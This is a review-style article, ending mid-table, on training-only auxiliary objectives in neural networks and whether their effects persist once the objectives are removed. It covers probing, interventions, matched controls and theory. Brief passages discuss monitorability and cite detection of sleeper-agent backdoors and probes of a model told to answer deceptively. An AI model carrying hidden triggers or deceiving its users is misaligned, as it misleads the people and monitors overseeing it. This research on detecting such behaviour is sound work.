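# Training-only auxiliary objectives and the internal representations of deployed models

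## What a training-only objective is and how it can leave a trace

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and developers usually freeze them before putting the model to use. A training-only objective is any loss or other training signal that shapes the weights but is absent when people use the model. For example, a developer may give the network a second task alongside the real one, penalise some pattern in its internal activity, have it imitate a teacher model that receives extra information, or add an instruction to its training prompts, and then remove the addition before release.

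Engineers have used training-only objectives for more than thirty years, mostly to make models more accurate. More recently, AI safety researchers have begun to hope that these objectives could leave a model with safer internal features, or with features that a monitor can read more easily. Whether this works depends on what the objective changes inside the network and how long the change lasts after the objective is removed.

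### How a loss changes the shared layers

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. The activations at a given layer are the network's representation of the input at that layer. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the layers share a channel called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each component reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so that the activations at any depth are the sum of everything written so far.

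A feature is a property of the input that one can read from a representation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the property is more strongly present the further the activations lie along that direction. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must also causally influence what the model does. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because a property can be readable from a representation without influencing the model's behavior.

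Training measures error with a loss, a single number that is high when the model's outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss shows how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training procedure computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of examples.

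Now give the network two outputs. A trunk with weights $\theta$ turns the input $x$ into a representation $h = f_\theta(x)$. A main head, with weights $\psi$, turns $h$ into the answer the developer wants. An auxiliary head, with weights $\phi$, turns the same $h$ into a prediction of something else. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The gradient for the trunk is

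$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial h} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial h}\right)$$

The main head receives a gradient only from the main loss and the auxiliary head only from the auxiliary loss, but the trunk receives both. When the developer deletes $\phi$, the weights in $\theta$ keep every update that the auxiliary loss contributed. *RoadMamba* (2025), a system that classifies road surfaces from images, follows this formula. It attaches small classification heads to two internal branches, adds their losses with a weight $\lambda$, and removes the heads after training, so they add no computation at run time.

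The equation guarantees that the auxiliary loss pushes on the trunk, but the push may not produce a useful change. If the trunk already contains what the auxiliary head needs, the head can learn to extract it and the trunk will hardly change. The two gradients can also conflict. *Wiring Matters* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports preliminary experiments in which an auxiliary loss destroyed the robot's ability to follow instructions once the loss's gradient reached the main network.

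In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the two gradients entirely separate. They split language models at the middle layer during fine-tuning. The task loss trains only the upper half, while the lower half learns only from an auxiliary head that tries to reconstruct the original input embeddings. That head is removed after training, so every change that fine-tuning makes to the lower half comes from a loss with no role in the finished model. When they had the head predict the next token instead, performance dropped severely.

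A toy problem in Caruana and de Sa's *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* illustrates what the auxiliary gradient can add. Their network received two numbers, A and B, in binary code and had to output a squashed version of A + B. The extra signal was a squashed version of A − B. For random A and B, the sum and the difference are practically uncorrelated, and supplying the difference as an additional input left the error almost unchanged (0.0647 against 0.0648). Training the network to predict the difference as an additional output reduced the error to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant gain over 50 trials, even though the extra output was not used in testing. Caruana and de Sa's explanation is that both functions require the network to decode the binary inputs, so learning one improves the decoding for the other. This fits the design well, but they based it on error rates and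 did not examine the hidden layer.

Around 1990, several researchers began to pass additional information to networks through the training signal. Abu-Mostafa (1992) worked on "hints", meaning prior knowledge or side information about the function to be learned, which could be built into extra error terms. Suddarth and Kergosien used extra outputs to inject rules, and Yu and Simmons (1990), in *Extra output biased learning*, pointed out that removing the extra output units after training leaves a smaller, faster network. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, turned this into a general method. In one problem, he ranked pneumonia patients by risk before admission to hospital. The database of 14,199 patients included 35 lab results that doctors usually obtain only after admission, so he used them as extra outputs instead of inputs. Errors fell by 6 to 12%, depending on what share of patients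 the model had to class as low-risk, although only three of the five comparisons were statistically significant. He also examined a network trained on 120 artificial functions and found that the more closely two functions were related, the more their outputs relied on the same hidden units.

### What is missing at use

In all of these networks, the missing part is an output head, or at least an output that nobody reads. A head doesn't have to be a separate module. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find the best move in a chess position and, at the same time, to predict the board after a move and identify legal moves, all through the ordinary text output. When training ends, the auxiliary tasks stop, but no part of the model is removed.

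A penalty on activations is a loss that the developer computes directly from the model's internal activations, without using its output. The penalty can, for instance, push the representations of two kinds of input apart or hold them close to those of an older copy of the model. After training, the developer drops the loss term but doesn't remove any part of the model.

A student model can learn to match the outputs of a teacher that has information the student will never see, such as a worked solution. Vladimir Vapnik calls this extra information "privileged information". In on-policy self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model. The student writes a response without the extra information, and training moves its predictions towards those of a copy that has it. The categories overlap, since Caruana's lab results were also privileged information, but were used as targets for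 an output head.

Developers can also change the model's prompts or activations only during training. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave it out at deployment so that the model shows less of the trait. Similarly, they can add a fixed vector to the activations during training, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and set $\alpha$ to zero afterwards. These methods can use an ordinary loss, so the two-part loss above does not describe them. The idea is that the instruction or vector already supplies part of the behavior that the training data reward, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

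*Wiring Matters* also describes a module that stays in the deployed model after being trained with an auxiliary loss. Its robot-control models have a head that predicts affordances, the places where a robot can usefully act on an object, and a connection that feeds these predictions back into the main network. When the connection started at zero and the network could already solve its task from existing features, the connection never grew. The predictions therefore did nothing at run time, and the head helped only through a smaller effect on how the rest of the network trained. So a module can be present in the deployed model and still act as a training-only objective.

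### Reading a trace, and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers look for a trace by probing a model's activations, intervening on them, and studying the model's behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the activations at one layer while the model's weights stay frozen. If the probe works on new inputs, the property is readable at that layer.

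A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that assigns random labels to words to show how much of the score is memorisation. Scores for different properties also can't be compared directly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe of the speech model wav2vec2 identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the speaker's identity shapes more of the representation. Finally, a probe tests only for a property that someone chose in advance, so it will miss a change nobody thought of, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses.

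The larger problem is that a probe can recover a feature the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same number of examples without the restriction. Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

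Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures the effect on the main task. Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues applied the removal test to a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped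 about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

That result comes from one probe in one model, but there is similar evidence from other models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as which category a thing belongs to were linearly readable in all four models it examined, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the same directions had only weak control over the model's word predictions. Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a vector can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the model does not normally take.

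Behaviour is the easiest thing to measure and usually what users care about, but it doesn't show where in the model a change occurred. A better score after auxiliary training could come from a reorganised trunk or from a slightly better main head, and two models with equal scores may work quite differently inside.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A readable feature may be enough for monitorability, meaning how well one can still detect a property from a model's activations or outputs. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, in which a simple linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). A safety filter only needs to catch the behaviour, so the detector's direction need not be the one that drives it. The claim that a training-only objective changed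 what the finished model computes with is stronger, and supporting it requires an intervention.

### The matched control

Probing or intervening on a single model cannot show that the training-only objective caused anything. Tense could be decoded from encoders trained on a task for which it wasn't useful. If an experimenter had added a tense-prediction loss to those encoders, they might well have concluded that the loss caused the encoders to represent tense. A matched control addresses this problem by providing a comparison model with the same data, training steps and capacity, but without the training-only objective.

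Caruana tested early on whether extra outputs help merely by adding noise to the gradient or by raising the effective learning rate in the first layer. He shuffled the extra targets among the training examples, which kept the outputs, the losses and the distribution of targets but broke the targets' connection to the inputs. The advantage of having extra outputs disappeared. Shuffled targets still take up capacity, so he also compared the network with extra outputs to single-task networks of many sizes.

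Data volume is another confounder, because an auxiliary task usually adds training examples. One of Kim and colleagues' models, trained on 100,000 chess positions with no auxiliary tasks, found the best move 20.6% of the time. Adding 200,000 examples about legal moves and their consequences raised this to 22.6%. Adding 200,000 main-task examples instead raised it to 22.2%, so more main-task data could produce most of the gain. The auxiliary tasks improved accuracy without requiring more best-move labels.

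Switching something off in a trained model is different from training a control model without it. *Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?* (2026) makes this distinction for speech models with an auxiliary input. Setting that input to zero after training gives the model an input unlike any in its training, and it may fail for that reason alone. The proper comparison is a model trained with the auxiliary input set to zero from the start.

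According to Barez and colleagues, the direction that represents a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and current methods for finding features cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. This also makes it harder to compare two models' internal representations. A probe fitted to the control may fail on the other model because the feature has rotated, so it is safer to fit a new probe to each.

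### What "removed" means

Papers describe a training-only objective as removed in three different situations. In the simplest, the developer discards the auxiliary head and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The deployed trunk is then identical to the one training produced, so any trace in it cannot fade. An experiment of this kind can show that a trace exists, but not how durable it is.

If the auxiliary loss is turned off partway through training by setting $\lambda$ to zero, only the main loss updates the trunk from then on. One would expect features that help the main task to stay and features that interfere with it to shrink. Features that don't affect the main task are harder to predict, since no gradient maintains them and they may drift as the weights around them change.

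The hardest case is later training for a different goal, such as when a company adapts a finished model to a new product. The new loss may reward the opposite of what the old objective encouraged.

Durability is only at stake when training continues, whether on the old task or a new one. A convenient measure of it is retention, the share of an objective's effect, relative to a matched control, that remains after further training without it. If $m$ is a probe score or a behavioural score,

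$$\text{retention} = \frac{m_{\text{objective}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{objective}}^{\text{before}} - m_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a probe reads some property with 90% accuracy from the model trained with the objective and 70% from its control, and that after the same further training it reads the property with 80% and 75% accuracy. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so retention is 25%. Looking only at the first model's fall from 90% to 80% would suggest that much of the effect had survived, which is why the control has to go through the further training too. The ratio means little when the original gap is small, because noise in the scores can then change it greatly.

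## What theory says about extra losses and shared features

How much of an auxiliary loss's effect survives depends largely on how tightly the main loss constrains the trunk's weights. If only one setting of those weights solves the main task, enough further training will bring the trunk to that setting, whatever an auxiliary loss did earlier. A lasting effect therefore requires a main loss with several equally good solutions, so that the auxiliary loss can select among them. The auxiliary task must also train the same trunk, or its gradient will never reach the deployed weights. Finally, any training after the auxiliary loss is removed must not push the weights away from the selected solution.

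Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that sharing the trunk matters. When they trained component skills separately and combined them only at inference, they did not recover the gains of joint training.

### A worked example

Suppose a trunk computes a single number, $h = w_1 a + w_2 b$, from two input features that vary around zero with variance 1. For instance, $a$ might measure an animal's shape and $b$ the background it usually appears against. In the main data the two always match, so $a = b$, and the target is $a$. Taking half the average squared error as the loss gives

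$$L_{\text{main}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it reaches $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is the matched control.

Now add auxiliary examples in which $a$ and $b$ vary independently and the target is still $a$. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2\right]$$

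which is zero only at $(1, 0)$. That point is also a perfect solution to the main task, so joint training ends there for any positive auxiliary weight $\lambda$. On the main data, the new trunk gives exactly the same outputs as the control. The difference appears only when someone changes $a$ without changing $b$: the new trunk responds fully and the control responds half as much.

If the developer switches the auxiliary examples off at this point, the weights don't change, because the main gradient at $(1, 0)$ is zero. The feature stays, and retention measured by $w_1 - w_2$ is 100%. The partial effect would also last if the developer switched the examples off earlier. From $(0.8, 0.1)$, training on the main loss would add 0.05 to each weight and leave the difference at 0.7.

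Many training procedures also use weight decay, which keeps weights small by adding a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $w_1 - w_2$ by $(1 - \eta\mu)$, because the main gradient still cancels out of the difference. If $\eta\mu = 0.0001$, half the difference is gone after about 6,930 steps and nine tenths after about 23,000. The weights drift back towards $(0.5, 0.5)$ while the main loss stays close to zero, so a developer who watched only that loss would not notice the change.

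New data can erase the feature much faster. Suppose that in later examples $a$ and $b$ vary independently and the target is $b$. These examples pull the weights towards $(0, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, $w_1 - w_2$ falls from 1 to 0 in about 69 steps and then turns negative.

### Why some networks remember a removed loss

A strictly convex loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has at most one minimum. If that minimum exists, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it from any starting point. A model trained to convergence after the developer removes an auxiliary loss therefore ends up the same as if that loss had never been used. The main loss in the worked example is convex but not strictly convex, because it is flat along a line of perfect solutions. Adding weight decay makes the total loss strictly convex, with a single minimum, which is why the feature faded.

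*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the order in which a network sees its training examples. In its convex setting, the solution that training converges to depends only on the last portion of the data. The study therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the previous phase's solution, so that earlier phases have an effect. According to the paper, training on non-convex problems could retain a memory of earlier phases without this penalty, but earlier experiments showed no clear sign of this.

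A small change to the worked example shows how depth can create that memory. Let the trunk have two layers, $h = v_1 w_1 a + v_2 w_2 b$, and write $c_1 = v_1 w_1$ and $c_2 = v_2 w_2$ for the strengths of the two paths. If the two weights on each path start out equal and positive, then under small steps on the main data

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = 2c_i\,(1 - c_1 - c_2)$$

Each path now grows in proportion to its current strength, so main training preserves the ratio between the paths' strengths, whereas in the one-layer trunk it preserved the difference. Suppose an auxiliary loss acts briefly and leaves the strengths at 0.1 and 0.01. Main training would then take the one-layer trunk to $(0.545, 0.455)$, close to its control, and the two-layer trunk to $(0.909, 0.091)$. Weight decay on all four weights shrinks both paths by the same proportion, so it doesn't remove the preference either.

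*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses competition of this kind in deep linear networks, whose layers multiply their inputs by weights with no nonlinear step in between. A temporary defect in one input can permanently change what such a network learns, depending on its depth and the structure of the data. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) summarises the mechanism as winner-take-all, with one half of the network compensating for the impaired half. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found the effect in deep linear networks but not in shallow ones. They also found that an auxiliary loss for reconstructing one sensor's signal from another's made networks much more resilient to such defects. If early training has this much influence, an auxiliary loss may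 have most of its lasting effect during the first part of training. Experiments that stop a regularizer early are meant to measure this.

The closest match to the case of a removed loss comes from Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*. They study networks built from two-layer paths like those above, with so many inputs that many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and they work out which solution training selects. Let $\beta_d$ be the strength with which a task uses feature $d$. When the network learns both tasks at once, and among all perfect solutions ends at the one with the smallest weights, it minimises

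$$2\sum_d \sqrt{(\beta_d^{\text{aux}})^2 + (\beta_d^{\text{main}})^2}$$

Suppose the main task needs a feature at strength 0.5. The extra penalty is about 0.24 if the auxiliary task uses that feature at strength 1, and 1 if the auxiliary task doesn't use it. Training therefore favors solving the main task with features that the auxiliary task also needs.

Lippl and Lindsey then consider a network that learns the auxiliary task first, receives new output weights of size $\gamma$, and trains on the main task alone until its error is zero. The final solution minimises

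$$\sum_d k_d\, q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_d^{\text{main}}}{k_d}\right), \quad k_d = |\beta_d^{\text{aux}}| + \gamma^2, \quad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}(z/2)$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the penalty for using a feature with strength 0.5 is about 0.25 if the auxiliary task left it at 1, and about 5.9 if the auxiliary task left it at 0.001. The result therefore depends on which features the auxiliary task built, even after that task has ended and the later training has converged. The main data can't remove this preference for features the auxiliary task built, because more than one solution fits the data.

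In simulations, both kinds of training generalised better than training on the main task alone when the tasks shared features. Lippl and Lindsey also trained image classifiers to tell two categories apart, using 98 other categories as the auxiliary task. A convolutional network benefited from both kinds of training, but a vision transformer benefited only when the auxiliary task came first. After the later training, the transformer's representation used fewer dimensions than before, nearly all of them inherited from the auxiliary phase. Lippl and Lindsey saw the same pattern in the convolutional network only when they scaled down its weights between the phases. Later training seems to build on existing features, but it may drop a planted safety feature that the new task doesn't need.

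### Which features an auxiliary task selects

The most detailed theory of how auxiliary tasks affect a representation comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The value of a state is the sum of future rewards the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. When rewards are rare, the main loss alone provides little signal for training the trunk. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that auxiliary predictions can still provide a signal in this case.

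Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a trunk can fit a single value function with one feature, the value itself, and represent nothing else about the environment. They then ask which $d$ features let linear heads predict a whole collection of value functions with the least average squared error. The answer is the collection's first $d$ principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation among the functions. A trunk with ten features and a thousand auxiliary targets will therefore keep the ten main patterns across the targets, and it may lose a target that resembles none of the others.

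The choice of targets therefore determines the features. Bellemare and colleagues recommend value functions at the extremes of what any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve. A representation's error on any other policy's values will be no larger than its worst error on these. Finding even one is computationally intractable in general, so they tested approximations in a small grid of four rooms. Their theorem describes the best representation for the auxiliary targets, but it does not cover joint training with a main loss or what happens after the targets are removed.

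In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) follow the features during training. Their agent uses temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the latest reward plus the model's own prediction for the next state. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one row of features per state, $P$ the matrix of probabilities of moving between states, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. With infinitely many value heads, fixed random head weights and no rewards, the features obey

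$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\Phi$$

Any pattern across the states that is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\nu$ shrinks at the rate $1 - \gamma\nu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pattern with $\nu = 0.99$ loses about 18% of its size in ten units of time, while one with $\nu = 0.5$ loses more than 99%. The patterns that shrink slowly change little between states that lead to one another. The features therefore come to reflect the layout of the environment, even though the agent has received no reward.

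All the patterns shrink, however, and the representation eventually collapses to zero. Lyle and Rowland prevent this by giving each head its own random reward function to predict. In Atari games, an agent with such heads generally did well where rewards were rare, notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although it was unstable in *Seaquest*. More variety among the heads doesn't always add features. In the same infinite limit, heads that predict values for several different policies produce the same dynamics as heads for the average policy, unless the groups of heads start in separate subspaces.

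Lyle and Rowland didn't remove the heads partway through, but their equations indicate that in this model, whether the trace lasts would depend on which heads remain. If the random rewards stop while the large set of value heads continues without any reward, the features start shrinking towards zero again. If only a single value head remains and its weights have fallen to zero, it sends no gradient to the trunk, so the features stay as they are.

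A more recent theorem concerns the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which trains an encoder so that a second network can predict the next observation's representation from the current observation's representation. The encoder can bring this prediction loss to zero by giving every observation the same representation. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a head that predicts some property of the observation. They prove that if both losses reach zero in a deterministic environment, two observations must have different representations whenever the property differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

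To test this, Yu and colleagues used images of zero to eight objects, actions that added or removed one object, and a reward for one particular count. The reward takes only two values, but the number of actions needed to reach the rewarded count differs between images with different counts, so the theorem predicts at least nine distinct representations. Training on both losses together produced nine clusters. The reward loss alone produced three rough groups, and the prediction loss alone produced a single cluster. The clusters sometimes spread out during training, and the plots show them at their most compact.

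The theorem requires both losses to stay at zero, so it doesn't rule out collapse after the auxiliary head is removed. When the prediction loss is zero, it has no gradient that would undo the nine clusters, but a collapsed representation would also give zero prediction loss. A small extra pressure such as weight decay could determine which representation the model ends up with, as in the worked example.

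### When task gradients agree or conflict

A small step along the auxiliary gradient lowers the main loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one weight, a main loss of $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, gradient descent on either loss increases the weight. At $\theta = 5$, the main loss still increases it, but the auxiliary loss decreases it. The same auxiliary loss can therefore help early in training and do harm later.

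Du and colleagues propose using the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine similarity with the main-task gradient is not negative, and they prove that training then still converges to a local minimum of the main loss. In an image-recognition test with an unrelated auxiliary class, the rule eventually recovered the accuracy of training on the main task alone, but it began to block the harm from the auxiliary task only after about 15,000 steps. They caution that cosine similarity is a local measure, and their proof doesn't guarantee that the auxiliary task helps.

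An auxiliary gradient can cause a lasting change even when it is perpendicular to the main gradient. In the worked example, the auxiliary gradient at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which is perpendicular to every gradient the main loss can produce. It does not affect the main loss, but it causes the entire lasting change. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets a cosine of 0 between the two gradients as meaning that the auxiliary labels have no impact on the main task, and a cosine of 1 as meaning that they teach nothing new. Neither the auxiliary examples that create the feature nor the later examples that destroy it ever conflict with the main gradient, because the dot product with the main gradient is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$ for both, which is never negative. Predicting whether a feature will last would require comparing the auxiliary gradient with the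 gradients from later training.

Conflict is also a poor predictor of whether an auxiliary task helps on new data. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained models on many combinations of tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimization, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on test data. For one task, recognising types of fish, the auxiliary tasks that conflicted most with it gave the best accuracy. A few epochs were usually enough to show whether joint training would help or hurt, even though the training loss was still far above its final value. This fits the idea that early training matters most, although Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't examine which features the models learned.

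### Help that leaves the solution unchanged

Auxiliary losses can also improve a model without selecting a different solution. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a student network that learns from a teacher network of the same size, with noise in the labels. The main and auxiliary targets come from the same hidden layer of the teacher, so the ideal student is the same with or without the auxiliary loss. Because of the noise, the student never settles and keeps fluctuating around the ideal weights. In the linear case, for a small learning rate, its error on the main task is

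$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\lambda(1 - \lambda)}{1 + \lambda}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error without the auxiliary task and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best auxiliary weight is $\lambda = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, whatever the correlation. It reduces the error by about 17% when $\rho = 1$ and by about 4% when $\rho = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$ the benefit disappears.

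Milanesio and colleagues did not test switching the auxiliary loss off, but setting $\lambda = 0$ in the formula returns the error to $\epsilon_0$. A model frozen while the loss was active would keep the benefit, but would lose it if training continued without the auxiliary loss. So better accuracy during auxiliary training doesn't by itself show that the trunk has learned a lasting feature.

The same study also found a more durable effect in nonlinear networks, where some starting weights lead to poor solutions. Across 900 combinations of teacher and starting weights, the student reached the ideal solution in 825 cases with the auxiliary task and 457 without it. Since the ideal solution also minimises the main loss, a student that reaches it with the auxiliary task should stay nearby after the task is removed. Milanesio and colleagues describe this part of the study as preliminary.

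### Assumptions that fail for large language models

Most of this theory concerns models far simpler than language models, except for a theorem about how multi-token prediction can lead a simplified transformer to reason backwards from a goal. Lippl and Lindsey assume a squared loss and zero training error, and don't settle whether their results hold for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. A language model can't reach zero loss in pretraining, because the same opening words can have many continuations. Its gradients never vanish as they do at $(1, 0)$, so noise keeps moving the weights. Yu and colleagues' theorem assumes a deterministic environment, which the same uncertainty rules out.

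Lyle and Rowland's theory assumes infinitely many fixed heads, but a language model with auxiliary heads has only a few, and all of them learn. In their own small simulations, the features developed different patterns from those the theory predicts when the head weights could change. Developers also usually train language models with Adam or a relative of it, which gives each weight its own step size, so the cancellation that protected $w_1 - w_2$ in the worked example may not hold.

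Another doubtful assumption is that $a$ and $b$ match in every main example. In a large body of text, two features that usually occur together will sometimes differ, so relying on one will give a slightly lower main loss than relying on the other. Suppose they vary independently in one main example in a hundred, and $b$ is the target in those cases. At a learning rate of 0.01, $w_1 - w_2$ falls from 1 to 0 in about 6,930 steps. If they vary independently in only one example in ten thousand, it takes about 693,000 steps. If $a$ is the target in the rare examples instead, retention will fall to zero because the control will eventually learn the feature too.

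Developers also change a language model's training objective after pretraining, often to several objectives at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that training on a weighted sum of losses may fail to find an update that improves every objective, and propose a way to combine gradients that reduces conflict. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) points out that convergence guarantees for classic methods of combining objectives typically assume convexity or determinism, neither of which fully holds in language model alignment. These guarantees also cover only the objectives still in training, so they do not ensure that a feature persists once the developer has removed its auxiliary loss.

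## What theory says about information available only in training

The auxiliary losses discussed so far train a network to predict something extra from its ordinary input. Privileged information can instead be an input during training, for example to a teacher or an extra head. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a general framework for this in 2009. Each training example has an input $x$, some privileged information $x^*$ and a label $y$, and the finished model must predict $y$ from $x$ alone. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of classifying biopsy images as cancerous or healthy. Past images come with a pathologist's written report, but a surgeon who needs an answer during an operation can't wait for one.

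### Modelling how hard each example is

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An SVM maps each input to features $\phi(x)$ by a fixed rule, then looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that put every example on the correct side of the boundary with some margin to spare. Real data rarely allow this, so each example $i$ gets a slack $\xi_i \geq 0$, the amount by which it may fall short. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, training minimises

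$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\left(\langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle + b\right) \geq 1 - \xi_i$$

where $C$ sets the price of slack. A hard example needs a lot of slack and an easy one needs none.

The slack variables are hard to learn because there is one for every training example. If an oracle supplied them, training would only have to find the boundary, and the bound on the classifier's excess error would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) write in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* that 100 examples could then be as useful as 10,000.

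SVM+ uses the privileged information as a stand-in for the oracle. It models the slack as

$$\xi_i = \langle w^*, \phi^*(x_i^*)\rangle + b^*$$

and finds $w$, $b$, $w^*$ and $b^*$ together. If the pathologist's report describes a sample as ambiguous, for instance, the formula can assign that image a high slack, and the boundary won't bend to fit it. After training, the developer drops $w^*$ and $b^*$, since predictions need only $w$ and $b$.

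The faster rate depends on how quickly the slack formula can be learned. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, in standard situations it is learned at the slow rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A gain requires privileged information that makes each example's difficulty easy to predict, and they say finding such information depends on the teacher's skill. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) studied a simplified version in which the privileged information marks training examples to ignore. They found an error in an earlier analysis and proved that worst-case guarantees can't improve on ordinary training unless the functions of the privileged information have capacity similar to or lower than the classifier's. Very detailed privileged information, such as high-resolution versions of low-resolution images, may therefore bring no guaranteed benefit.

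SVM+ also cannot change a model's features, because the rule $\phi$ is fixed before training. It only changes how much each example influences the boundary. Sharoni and Sabato cite a proof that an SVM with suitable weights on its training examples can reproduce any SVM+ solution. But in a neural network, the trunk learns its features, so privileged information could in principle change them.

### Soft labels and shared trunks

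Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a method for any kind of model, called generalized distillation. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label from the privileged information.
2. Record the teacher's soft labels $s_i$, its probabilities for each class. A temperature setting can make them less extreme.
3. Train a student that sees only $x$ to match a mixture of the true labels and the soft labels, by minimising $(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\,\ell(s_i, f(x_i))$, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss.

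"Unifying distillation and privileged information" argues that a student learns faster from a teacher that was trained with the extra information. The argument assumes that, with $n$ training examples, the student alone learns at the slow rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the teacher learns at the fast rate of $1/n$, and the student learns from the teacher at a rate of $1/n^\alpha$ with $\alpha > \frac{1}{2}$. The paper justifies the last assumption by noting that a soft label carries more information than a hard one, but doesn't prove it.

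In four simulations, each with 200 training examples and 50 input variables, the results depended heavily on the kind of privileged information.

| Privileged information | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained normally | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
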